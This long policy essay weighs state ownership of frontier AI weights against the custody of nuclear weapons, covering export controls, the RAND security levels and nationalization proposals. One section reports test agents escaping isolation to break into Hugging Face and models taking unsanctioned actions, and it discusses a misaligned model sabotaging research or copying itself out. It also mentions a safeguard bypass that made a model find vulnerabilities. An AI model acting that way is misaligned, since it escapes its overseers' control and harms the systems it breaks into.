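Advocates of state ownership, and critics such as the technology analyst Ben Thompson, have since cited this dispute in their arguments. A copy of the weights would have solved part of the Pentagon's problem, because Anthropic can't change or withdraw a file it no longer controls. That would have mostly removed the fear that Katsas found reasonable. But Anthropic also trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals would have come with the file. The department would have needed engineers to remove them through further training and check that nothing else had broken. By contrast, the locks built into a nuclear bomb are ones the government ordered.

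### The order of June 12, 2026

While the Pentagon was trying to stop using Claude, the rest of the government wanted earlier access to it. An executive order of June 2 asked developers to volunteer their most capable new models for inspection. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government would get models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners did. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts this arrangement with the European Union's, where the AI Office can demand access to a model under a published law. One of Gold's sources said officials had also discussed banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but had never put the idea in a draft.

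On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, to find and fix flaws in important software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either version without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed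 export".

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The order was aimed at foreigners, but the shutdown also cut off Americans, including those using Mythos 5 to defend networks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw.

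### The reasons for the order

Lutnick did not explain in detail what had alarmed him. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that he wrote of a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a more specific account, in which researchers at Amazon, a large Anthropic investor, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

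Anthropic says that in its tests, three weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. But a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the flaw, and the government has not published its evidence. If Anthropic's tests are right, however, the order did not keep this capability from Chinese intelligence, because a Chinese model already had it.

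The US government also had early access to Fable 5. Anthropic says that American and British officials and outside testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before its release. Early access did not prevent an emergency three days after launch, but it may have helped the government and Anthropic resolve it quickly.

Parts of the legal basis were weak. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department inform a single company that it needs a license because its goods might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. An essayist on the Harvard Law Review blog found the choice of that rule odd because Lutnick's ban applied worldwide. The essayist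 also asked whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model over the internet, since the weights stay where they are and only text crosses the border.

No court had ruled on these questions by the time the order ended, and few officials had considered them. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

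### How it ended

On June 26 the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. The list included government agencies, and the exemption covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organizations (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 the department lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

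In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious misuse, staff to work alongside official testers, and a share of its computing power for government research.

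Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right" to reinstate the license requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments (*Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*). OpenAI had also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 the week before under federal pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome of the standoff a "fragile truce".

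RUSI reports that after a G7 meeting in June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The government's lawyers still defended the Pentagon's designation through the autumn. RUSI's analysis also considers allied countries, where users had learned that they could lose a frontier model overnight. This gives their governments a reason to build their own models or to rely on open ones, many of them Chinese.

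### Stopping a model and getting one

| Model | Who owned the weights | Who guarded them | Who decided on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | Probably OpenAI | Los Alamos for its copy, OpenAI for the rest | Los Alamos, within terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Claude in the Pentagon | Anthropic | Anthropic and its cloud partners | The Pentagon, within Anthropic's two limits |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Anthropic, until the Commerce Department required a license |

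The government found it much easier to stop a model than to get one on its own terms. Lutnick needed only one letter to stop a model, with no judge, new statute or purchase. The threat of another letter then helped the government secure the early access that the June 2 order had only requested, again without owning anything.

The Pentagon had a harder task because it needed Anthropic to do something. Officials set a deadline, threatened compulsion and blacklisted the company, but it still kept its two limits. The Pentagon avoided real difficulty because other developers had accepted its terms. If there had been only one supplier, or if every supplier had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to give way or carry out its threat to take the technology.

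The government also could not control use very precisely, and its attempt to exclude foreigners ended up excluding everyone. A state that owned the weights and ran the service would also have trouble identifying foreigners at login, unless it required identity documents from hundreds of millions of users.

None of these episodes made a company's weights harder to steal. The June order briefly kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from its newest model, which might have blocked a thief among them, but the weights stayed on the same machines. Officials feared what customers could do with the model, so they restricted access and left the company to protect the weights.

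Ownership would have helped the government most against a supplier that refuses. With the right engineers, the Pentagon could have removed Anthropic's limits, and the company could not have withdrawn the model. The government would still have needed people it doesn't employ to build the next model. Ownership would also have removed an obstacle to abuse by the state. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance was a private company's decision that no voter had approved, and officials had reason to resent it. But if the government had owned Claude, only Congress, the courts or its own employees could have refused.

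## What protecting weights requires, and what a state could add

American AI companies guard the weights of their own models, so the case for state custody depends partly on how well they do it. The usual measure is the scale of five security levels RAND published in 2024.

### The five security levels

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Typical measures, added to those of lower levels |
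|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone indiscriminately | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defense |
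| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it is less confident about SL5, the highest level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

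SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacking state. RAND's SL4 attackers can run operations at that level more than 100 times a year, but a state makes only a handful of targets a top priority. A company at SL4 is therefore safe only while no major power makes it a top priority, and frontier weights are an obvious candidate.

The number of layers matters because attackers have to get past all of them. If an attacker has an even chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past two is 1 in 4, past four is 1 in 16, and past eight is 1 in 256. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but the checks at Minot did not. If one administrator's password opens three layers, for example, they count as one.

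Layers also protect only the route they cover. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-ins. If each category gave an attacker an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 0.37

Closing one category completely would reduce this only to about 34 percent, so RAND advises companies to finish one level in every category before spending heavily on the next.

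In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. RAND left out measures that would need new scientific research, so the obstacles are mostly engineering, money and lost productivity. Companies would have to rethink how they build data centers, supervise everyone who enters and accept hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND expected some of this work to take years.

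RAND's experts agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to people numbering in the low tens. The scale is a useful summary of expert opinion, but nobody has tested it against actual thefts.

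### Where developers stand in late 2026

Most public evidence suggests the leading companies are at about SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, calls their security broadly equivalent to that level, which would mean they can defend against criminals and ordinary insiders but not a determined foreign state. Anthropic's 2025 description of its protections fits that estimate, because it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed employees from the threats covered.

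The same essay gives a reason to doubt that they meet even SL3 consistently. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, on the day the company was opening the model to selected organizations. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but RAND expects a company at SL3 to hold suppliers, such as this contractor, to its own standard.

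*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) gives a harsher assessment, relying on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Gladstone found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center, and thought Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important weights and designs. Neither claim is backed by a publicly documented theft, and paralyzing a data center is different from stealing what is on its computers.

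The companies' own documents are hard to compare. Mitch and colleagues found that the security plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of at least six outside standards and frameworks. They also checked the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 against five sets of official or industry guidance, and found that several had no detailed standard, including limits on outgoing data and the monitoring of people who work with weights. Auditors therefore have no agreed test for whether a company that promises these measures carries them out properly.

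### Work toward SL5

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, runs the SL5 Task Force to prepare companies for the highest security level. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the institute, more than 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security officials. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first version of the task force's standard, which dates from March.

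The edition that the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated in June has 43 controls meant to protect against nation-states by 2028 or 2029. It covers facilities, hardware and staff first because companies have to plan these years ahead. In the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture*, each set of weights stays in an enclave inside a single facility. The enclave's connection to the outside is physically too slow for a thief to send the weights out, even if every other defense fails. Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted physical media.

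The SL5 Task Force (2026) doesn't expect companies to live under these rules immediately. Its goal is for a company to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. This makes preparation less burdensome, since a company can build suitable facilities now and put off the daily inconvenience. The weakness is that someone has to decide early enough. If a foreign service learned of a breakthrough on the day the switch began, it would have up to six months to steal the weights before the protection was complete.

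In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach that level faster. Such an effort would need government help but not government ownership, and the task force already works with companies that keep ownership of their models.

### Lessons from other high-risk industries

In many American industries, private companies hold dangerous or sensitive things while an outside body checks their security. Mitch and colleagues, also at RAND, compared eight such systems (their text says seven), covering nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the electric grid, classified contracts, other defense work, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

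They found that every system needed a capable overseer, clear requirements, independent checks and credible penalties, and that security slipped when any of these was weak. The evidence on independent checks is the most striking. The Pentagon let defense contractors certify their own computer security until auditors checked a sample of them in 2019 and found that they lacked basic protections. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing hospitals and insurers.

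Overseers need staff as well as legal powers. The number of federal health-records investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, while complaints rose. Guidance on computer security at chemical plants went more than ten years without an update. The law authorizing the chemical security program then expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce the program. A licensing system for AI could lapse the same way if Congress gave it an expiry date.

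Nuclear regulators have stronger leverage because nobody can run a reactor without a license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke a license, and it publishes its enforcement actions. It inspects plants with repeated or serious problems more often.

Mitch and colleagues sketch four options for AI, from the strictest to the loosest:

| Option | Who takes part | Who checks | Main penalty |
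|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and hackers | Fines, suspension of training or release |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Accredited private auditors | Loss of government business |
| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers | Private auditors | Loss of the certificate, publicity |
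| Voluntary cooperation | Volunteers | Nobody in particular | None |

They don't pick one option as the best. They think officials who expect AI to cause catastrophic harm may need the first option, while officials with a milder view could start with the others. They also acknowledge that there was too little public data on breaches to show which existing system protects best. They spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and some federal officials declined interviews during the change of administration.

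Even the strictest option would fall far short of nuclear-style protection. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million. But one suggested cap on total fines is 2 percent of annual revenue, which would be $1 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Such a cap depends on what the company earns and has little to do with the harm a thief could do. NUMEC's bill for its missing uranium also bore little relation to the potential harm. Halting the training of a new model would hurt a company more than such a fine.

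The standards in this option would mostly aim at SL3 and SL4. The option for federal use is stricter for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data, for which it requires SL5. If RAND's 2024 judgment still holds, no company could meet that requirement for a model it also serves to the public.

### What a state can supply without custody

A company can buy physical security and hire good engineers, but it can't read a foreign government's communications. Mitch and colleagues want intelligence agencies to give threats to AI companies higher priority and to send the companies declassified summaries. One industry expert told them that officials share too many technical warnings, which companies can get elsewhere, and too few assessments of whether a foreign state is targeting a company. An executive deciding whether to pay for SL4 needs those assessments more than the technical warnings.

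Catching spies is also the government's job. Arnold cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. He objects that such cases usually begin after the spy is inside, which is a good argument for vetting people earlier. The government could check a company's employees for links to foreign intelligence without giving them clearances, which might let it include foreigners. It would need new legal authority, and the agency that investigates people for clearances already has a backlog.

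Officials can also test a company's defenses by attacking them. Commercial testing teams typically work for two or three months, whereas one team from the government's cybersecurity agency spent eight months on a single federal agency. Some military teams use classified reports to imitate the methods of particular foreign services. But these teams are short of staff, and the cybersecurity agency lost some of its testers in early 2025. Companies might also hesitate to show their weaknesses to a government that may later regulate them.

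Physical force is harder for the state to share with companies. RAND's list of attacks on model weights includes armed break-ins and even military takeovers, and no company can be expected to resist an army. But the government can defend a private site, as it would a private reactor attacked by an enemy state. Only the state can provide classified networks, and these protect only the copies of a model that run on them.

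The government can therefore supply almost everything on this list while the company keeps the weights. The June 2026 order on early access to models already does part of this. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker's estimate that the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026. A full 30-day review would take up about 60 percent of that time. An agency with custody of every new model would have to test, secure and install one from each company about every seven weeks.

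Developers are better placed than a government custodian to do this work. They know their own software, can change it quickly and employ the people who understand the model. Mitch and colleagues worry that regulators would lack the expertise to keep requirements current, and a government custodian would have the same problem in its daily work.

Custody would also let the state forgo using the model. At SL5, RAND would have a company leave a serious fault unrepaired if fixing it meant connecting an outside device to the isolated network. A government with no customers might find that easier than a company losing money every minute. But an agency that relies on the model for spying or war has its own reasons to cut corners on security, as the CIA's hacking unit did. Without custody, the government could still pay a company to accept the loss, or require the company and all its competitors to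 accept it.

### A sealed model and a deployed one

At SL5, RAND requires weights to stay on an isolated network, except for "production use", the service that customers pay for. That exception covers most of what a frontier company does with a finished model.

Only the company's staff can use a sealed research model, and only in one building. If 500 researchers each take out 200,000 tokens a day, more text than a person can read in a working day, the total at four bytes a token is 400 megabytes a day. A thief who controlled all of this traffic would need 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to remove a terabyte of weights. The same thief could finish in about 14 hours through the commercial service for 100,000 simultaneous users.

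The sealed model is also easier to guard because it has one site and a short list of users. A deployed model runs wherever there are enough chips. If it runs in 20 data centers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent. Any text its customers send could also contain an attack.

Sealing the building makes even research harder. Staff need new software, fresh data and access to the internet, and anything brought into the building could have been sabotaged. A company that trains a model across several sites would have to concentrate the work in one place or move data between sites on disks. Engineers who can't connect their usual tools will work more slowly than those at a competitor that skips the precautions.

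Hardware may eventually narrow the gap between the two. RAND recommended developing a hardened box that holds the weights, runs the model on them and releases only its answers. Banks have long used small devices like this to protect encryption keys. A year later, Mitch and colleagues still described scaling such boxes to frontier models as an open problem. Chips that keep weights encrypted outside a sealed area were already on sale, but nobody had run them at the scale of the largest data centers.

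Until then, a developer can seal some models and deploy others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with internal models, which often have no outside users. A company could keep its strongest model sealed and sell access to a smaller one trained on the strongest model's answers. A thief in a commercial data center could then steal only the smaller model, but customers would also be limited to it. If the company later released the strongest model, its weights would spread to many data centers, and sealing would have protected them only for the months before release.

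A state that took sole custody would face the same choice, and the shutdown of June 2026 showed on a small scale what the public would lose if the state sealed the weights.

### When the model itself breaks the rules

All of these measures are designed for threats from people. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated.

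The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests. A state that held the weights would have to manage this risk as well as theft, and possession alone would not help.

The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* treats a misaligned model, one whose behavior departs from what its developers intend, as a distinct kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Some defenses against thieves also work against such a model. A connection physically too slow for a spy to send out the weights is also too slow for the model, and logs protected by hardware are harder for either to alter.

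Nuclear custody rules about people transfer less well to AI agents. The two-person rule works because a thief's partner is unlikely to be a thief too. At Hugging Face, more than half the agents took part in the same unauthorized act. Copies of one model have the same training and are likely to go wrong together, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Someone else has to approve what the agents do, but people read far more slowly than agents work.

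## Proposals to hold frontier models as the bomb is held, and the objections

Several writers want the government to own frontier models, even though it could do a great deal to secure the weights while companies kept them. Most of these writers say little about how to guard the weights. Their arguments are about how dangerous the models may become and who should have that much power, and their main precedent is the atomic bomb.

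### From forecast to demand

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, mostly in the form of a forecast. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought officials would never leave the job to a San Francisco startup, and he compared doing so to building the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise". He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed, or a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site.

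Theft was central to Aschenbrenner's case. He thought the companies could not keep out Chinese intelligence on their own, and he worried at least as much about losing research ideas as about losing model weights. Later advocates of state ownership have mostly dropped this part of the argument.

Later in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons notes that by February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed, but there is no public sign of such a project. On June 5, 2026 President Trump signed a more modest memorandum. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers against foreign adversaries and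 to work more closely with the companies that own them.

Daalder went further in August 2026, arguing that the state should own the most dangerous AI, as it owns the bomb. He argues that every company and country fears that if it slows down, someone less careful will get ahead, so it is useless to ask them to regulate themselves. He admits that he has no "tidy policy prescription", but he offers an idea he calls outlandish, in which Anthropic's investors could sell the company to the European Union, which he credits with a real commitment to safety, instead of listing it on the stock market.

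The price alone makes this unlikely. Daalder cites estimates that a listing could raise a trillion dollars or more, which probably refers to the value of the whole company. That is more than four times the EU's annual budget of roughly €190 billion. Washington can also block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, and in June it briefly barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. The EU, unlike some of its members, has never held nuclear weapons or run a large intelligence service. Anthropic later went public, on November 19, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*, so a buyer would now also have to win over its public shareholders.

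Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, called for nationalization on October 30. Many readers thought he wanted a bailout, and three days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and sees the Defense Production Act as the means of nationalizing the companies. His reasons include the risk of catastrophe, the loss of white-collar jobs, and the companies' growing role in the security agencies.

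American law makes confiscation very difficult. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the 1946 act offered it even for bomb material. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, and in 1953 Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman's proposal would need a new statute, and the owners would still have a strong claim to be paid.

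### Thompson on private power

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written in March 2026 during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the technology analyst Ben Thompson took the nuclear comparison literally to see what would follow, but he did not advocate state ownership. Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied that nuclear weapons change what states can do to each other, since the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI will matter as much, he argued, a company that controls it and sets terms for the military is building a power base that could rival the state.

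He thinks no state will tolerate that. Unless the company leaves decisions about use to Congress and the President, he expects the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive. He concedes that current models are nowhere near strong enough to rival the American military, and he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed.

Thompson distinguishes his argument from that of Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, who says elected leaders rather than executives should decide how the military fights. Thompson is mostly predicting what people with guns will do, and the prediction could be right even if the result were bad. His argument is about who has authority over a model's use and hardly addresses theft. A government could have the final say over use while the weights stayed on badly guarded servers.

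The government can also get that say for less money than it would take to buy a company. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit official use of their products, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. This works as long as another supplier will accept the government's terms, as several did in the Pentagon's dispute. If none would, the government would face the choice Thompson describes.

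### What the proposals assume

Daalder and Ackerman differ about who should take over and who should pay, but an argument for holding models as the bomb is held needs all of these claims:

- frontier models are, or soon will be, as dangerous as nuclear weapons;
- only a state should own something that dangerous;
- a state that took the leading models would have something close to a monopoly;
- it would guard them better than their present owners do;
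- it would not misuse them itself.

### How dangerous the models are

Daalder relies largely on testimony. He cites Amodei and Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, and then announced that he would leave his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

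Such fears are evidence, but it is hard to know how much weight to give them. Ackerman calls the industry's leaders "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers" and notes that many people suspect them of exaggerating the danger to raise the value of their companies. He says outsiders can't tell whether they are seeing an extinction machine, a fraud or both. But he also calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, a claim that depends on the insiders being at least partly right. Tsimerman is a more persuasive witness than a chief executive because he gave up a career at its peak, although he joined a company that is building the technology.

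Amodei's nuclear comparison is also a forecast, so anyone who wanted a takeover today would have to justify it by models that do not yet exist. The forecast could easily be right, which gives the government good reason to prepare facilities and legal powers in advance. If the forecast proved wrong, those preparations would have cost far less than owning the companies.

### What companies may already hold

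Daalder says that the United States does not let private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons. Companies may not own or sell them, but contractors do build them at government plants, and two private plants hold bomb-grade uranium under license.

His other examples are civilian nuclear power, which international inspectors check, and drugs, which must pass trials before companies may sell them. Both combine private ownership with public supervision. Only the finished weapon supports state ownership, and it has no civilian use. Amodei's comparison was with nuclear material, which Congress has let companies own since 1964.

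Gibbons makes a better case against leaving the decisions to companies. She thinks the nuclear comparison is most useful as a warning about single decision-makers, but voters choose the President and Congress can impeach him, whereas an AI executive answers to investors. She concludes that every developer needs binding oversight, but she does not call for state ownership.

### Rivals and open weights

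A government that took over one AI company today would gain a much smaller advantage than the United States had in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Zvi reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. If the EU had bought Anthropic that month, it would have owned one of two roughly equal models.

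To get close to a monopoly, Washington would have to take over every leading American developer, and it still wouldn't control Chinese developers or open-weight models. If the UK estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months is right, then at the 2026 pace of releases the state would have exclusive control of only each company's last two to four models. Anyone could download a rough equivalent of the older ones.

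The American lead might also shrink. If it is six months, and the disruption of a takeover slows American progress by a quarter while rivals keep the same pace, the lead would fall by a quarter of a month every month and disappear after two years. This estimate is too pessimistic if rivals depend on copying American models, since sealing those models would slow the rivals too.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht gives the strongest reason to think a state could hold its lead. AI depends on chips, large data centers and heavy investment, which he says a government can reach much more easily than printing presses or encryption software. The government could also use its best models to watch other developers, track chips and pull further ahead. Leicht expects American officials to restrict open models because anyone who has the weights can train out the safeguards. This could work fairly well inside the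 United States and among its allies, but China makes its own models and some of its own chips, and American officials can't inspect its data centers.

An American state monopoly on frontier models could also give China a reason to attack or sabotage the project. Thompson argues that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons and China can't get the chips for it, China has a similar reason to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make them, so that nobody gets AI. Some strategists want to rely on the threat of such attacks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure.

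Thompson himself favors spreading the technology. He thinks the best defense against AI is other AI, so open models are safer in the end than a few closed ones. This is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix with the same tools attackers use. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't give everyone else a vaccine in time.

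A national monopoly on frontier models would be partial and would need constant renewal. It could still be worth having if defenders could repair critical software in the few months before attackers had an equivalent model. Anthropic pursued that aim in June 2026 without state ownership by giving selected organizations early access to Mythos 5.

### Who would guard the models

Los Alamos and the CIA each lost secrets to a single employee, so state ownership doesn't ensure better security. Advocates would also have to say which agency should hold the models. The civilian body that knows most about frontier models is probably the federal testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.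 The Y-12 uranium plant alone planned to spend 15 times the center's budget on security in 2012. In April 2026 the center's director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement left after a few months. By November the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

The Energy Department and the National Security Agency have far more money and experience with secrecy, but giving them the models would shift power toward the weapons and intelligence agencies.

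Adam Thierer objects to government control on economic grounds in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He separates "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns a company outright, from "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each big AI company, and Thierer cites reports that Trump officials have held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. He rejects all of these, arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, whereas trial and error in a competitive market reveals which ones work.

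Thierer's argument has some support in the nuclear record, since Eisenhower had similar reasons for letting companies into atomic energy. But his alternatives, broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, would not do much to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights. He also groups shareholdings with outright ownership, although a shareholding like the one Sanders wants would leave the weights where they are.

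### Power in the custodian's hands

The last assumption, that the state would use the models properly, is probably the weakest. Leicht thinks a state lockdown of frontier AI is coming whether or not anyone argues for it. In his account, officials can begin without a new law by telling developers they want a say in decisions that affect security. Developers agree, partly because they fear what the government would do otherwise and partly because their own products alarm them. The companies can promise only that theft or misuse is unlikely, which doesn't satisfy an intelligence official who wants certainty. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, but he worries that control will end up with the intelligence agencies or with "capricious political appointees", who could then use AI to make their position permanent.

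He wants to divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the President and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. Congress tried something like this when it gave the bomb to a civilian commission, but the military gradually took over custody, usually for the sake of speed. Models that act within seconds would create even more pressure to give the military custody.

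The shift has already begun in one respect. The June memorandum leaves responsibility for military AI with the chain of command rather than outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the federal testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think closeness to the President could bring it more money.

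Gibbons lists the safeguards against a bad President: impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment, and the military's duty to refuse an unlawful order. The first two are slow. Refusal works for nuclear weapons because a launch requires the cooperation of many people. An official who wanted to use a model against political opponents might need only a few engineers, because the model would do work that once took hundreds of analysts. Thompson, who wants elected officials to have the final say, shares this worry about surveillance. He points out that many old protections existed only because spying on everyone took too much effort, and he wants new laws to replace them.

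Private control has its own dangers, but when a company refuses a government's request, as Anthropic did, courts and the public can examine the dispute. If the state owned the model, the request would be an internal order that people outside the government might never hear about.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Some critics think the nuclear comparison itself is misleading, apart from the question of ownership. An essay published by *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which Minval carried in Russian translation, argues that the comparison overstates the success of nuclear control. In 1963 Kennedy expected 15 to 25 countries to have the bomb within a decade, and only nine have it now. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under heavy American pressure, Israel bombed those of Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped partly because of the cost. India, Israel,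 North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to get the bomb.

The essay's other objections concern AI itself. Inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the ingredients of AI. States created the bomb, but private companies create most AI and move faster than governments can regulate them. Nuclear technology has relatively few uses, while AI is spreading through the whole economy. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The escapes of test models in 2026 alarmed Washington but did no large-scale damage, and the essay expresses doubt that such incidents can sustain public pressure for controls.

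Much of this criticism targets plans for an international agency or treaty, but the point about tracking also applies to custody within one country. So does the point about private origins, because the government would have to take from companies something it never made. The history of proliferation also matters for a national monopoly, because if determined states could get the bomb despite sanctions and air strikes, they can probably train a strong model.

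Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that they deal with the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Custody of finished weapons is not among these subjects, though one author she cites discusses coded locks for AI.

She agrees that the two technologies differ greatly but says the comparison is still useful in three ways. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. It offers warnings, including about policies that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all atomic energy under international control.

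The warnings matter most for state ownership. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, concluded from Soviet spying that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would not stop key ideas from leaking, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Other writers observed that publishing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips.

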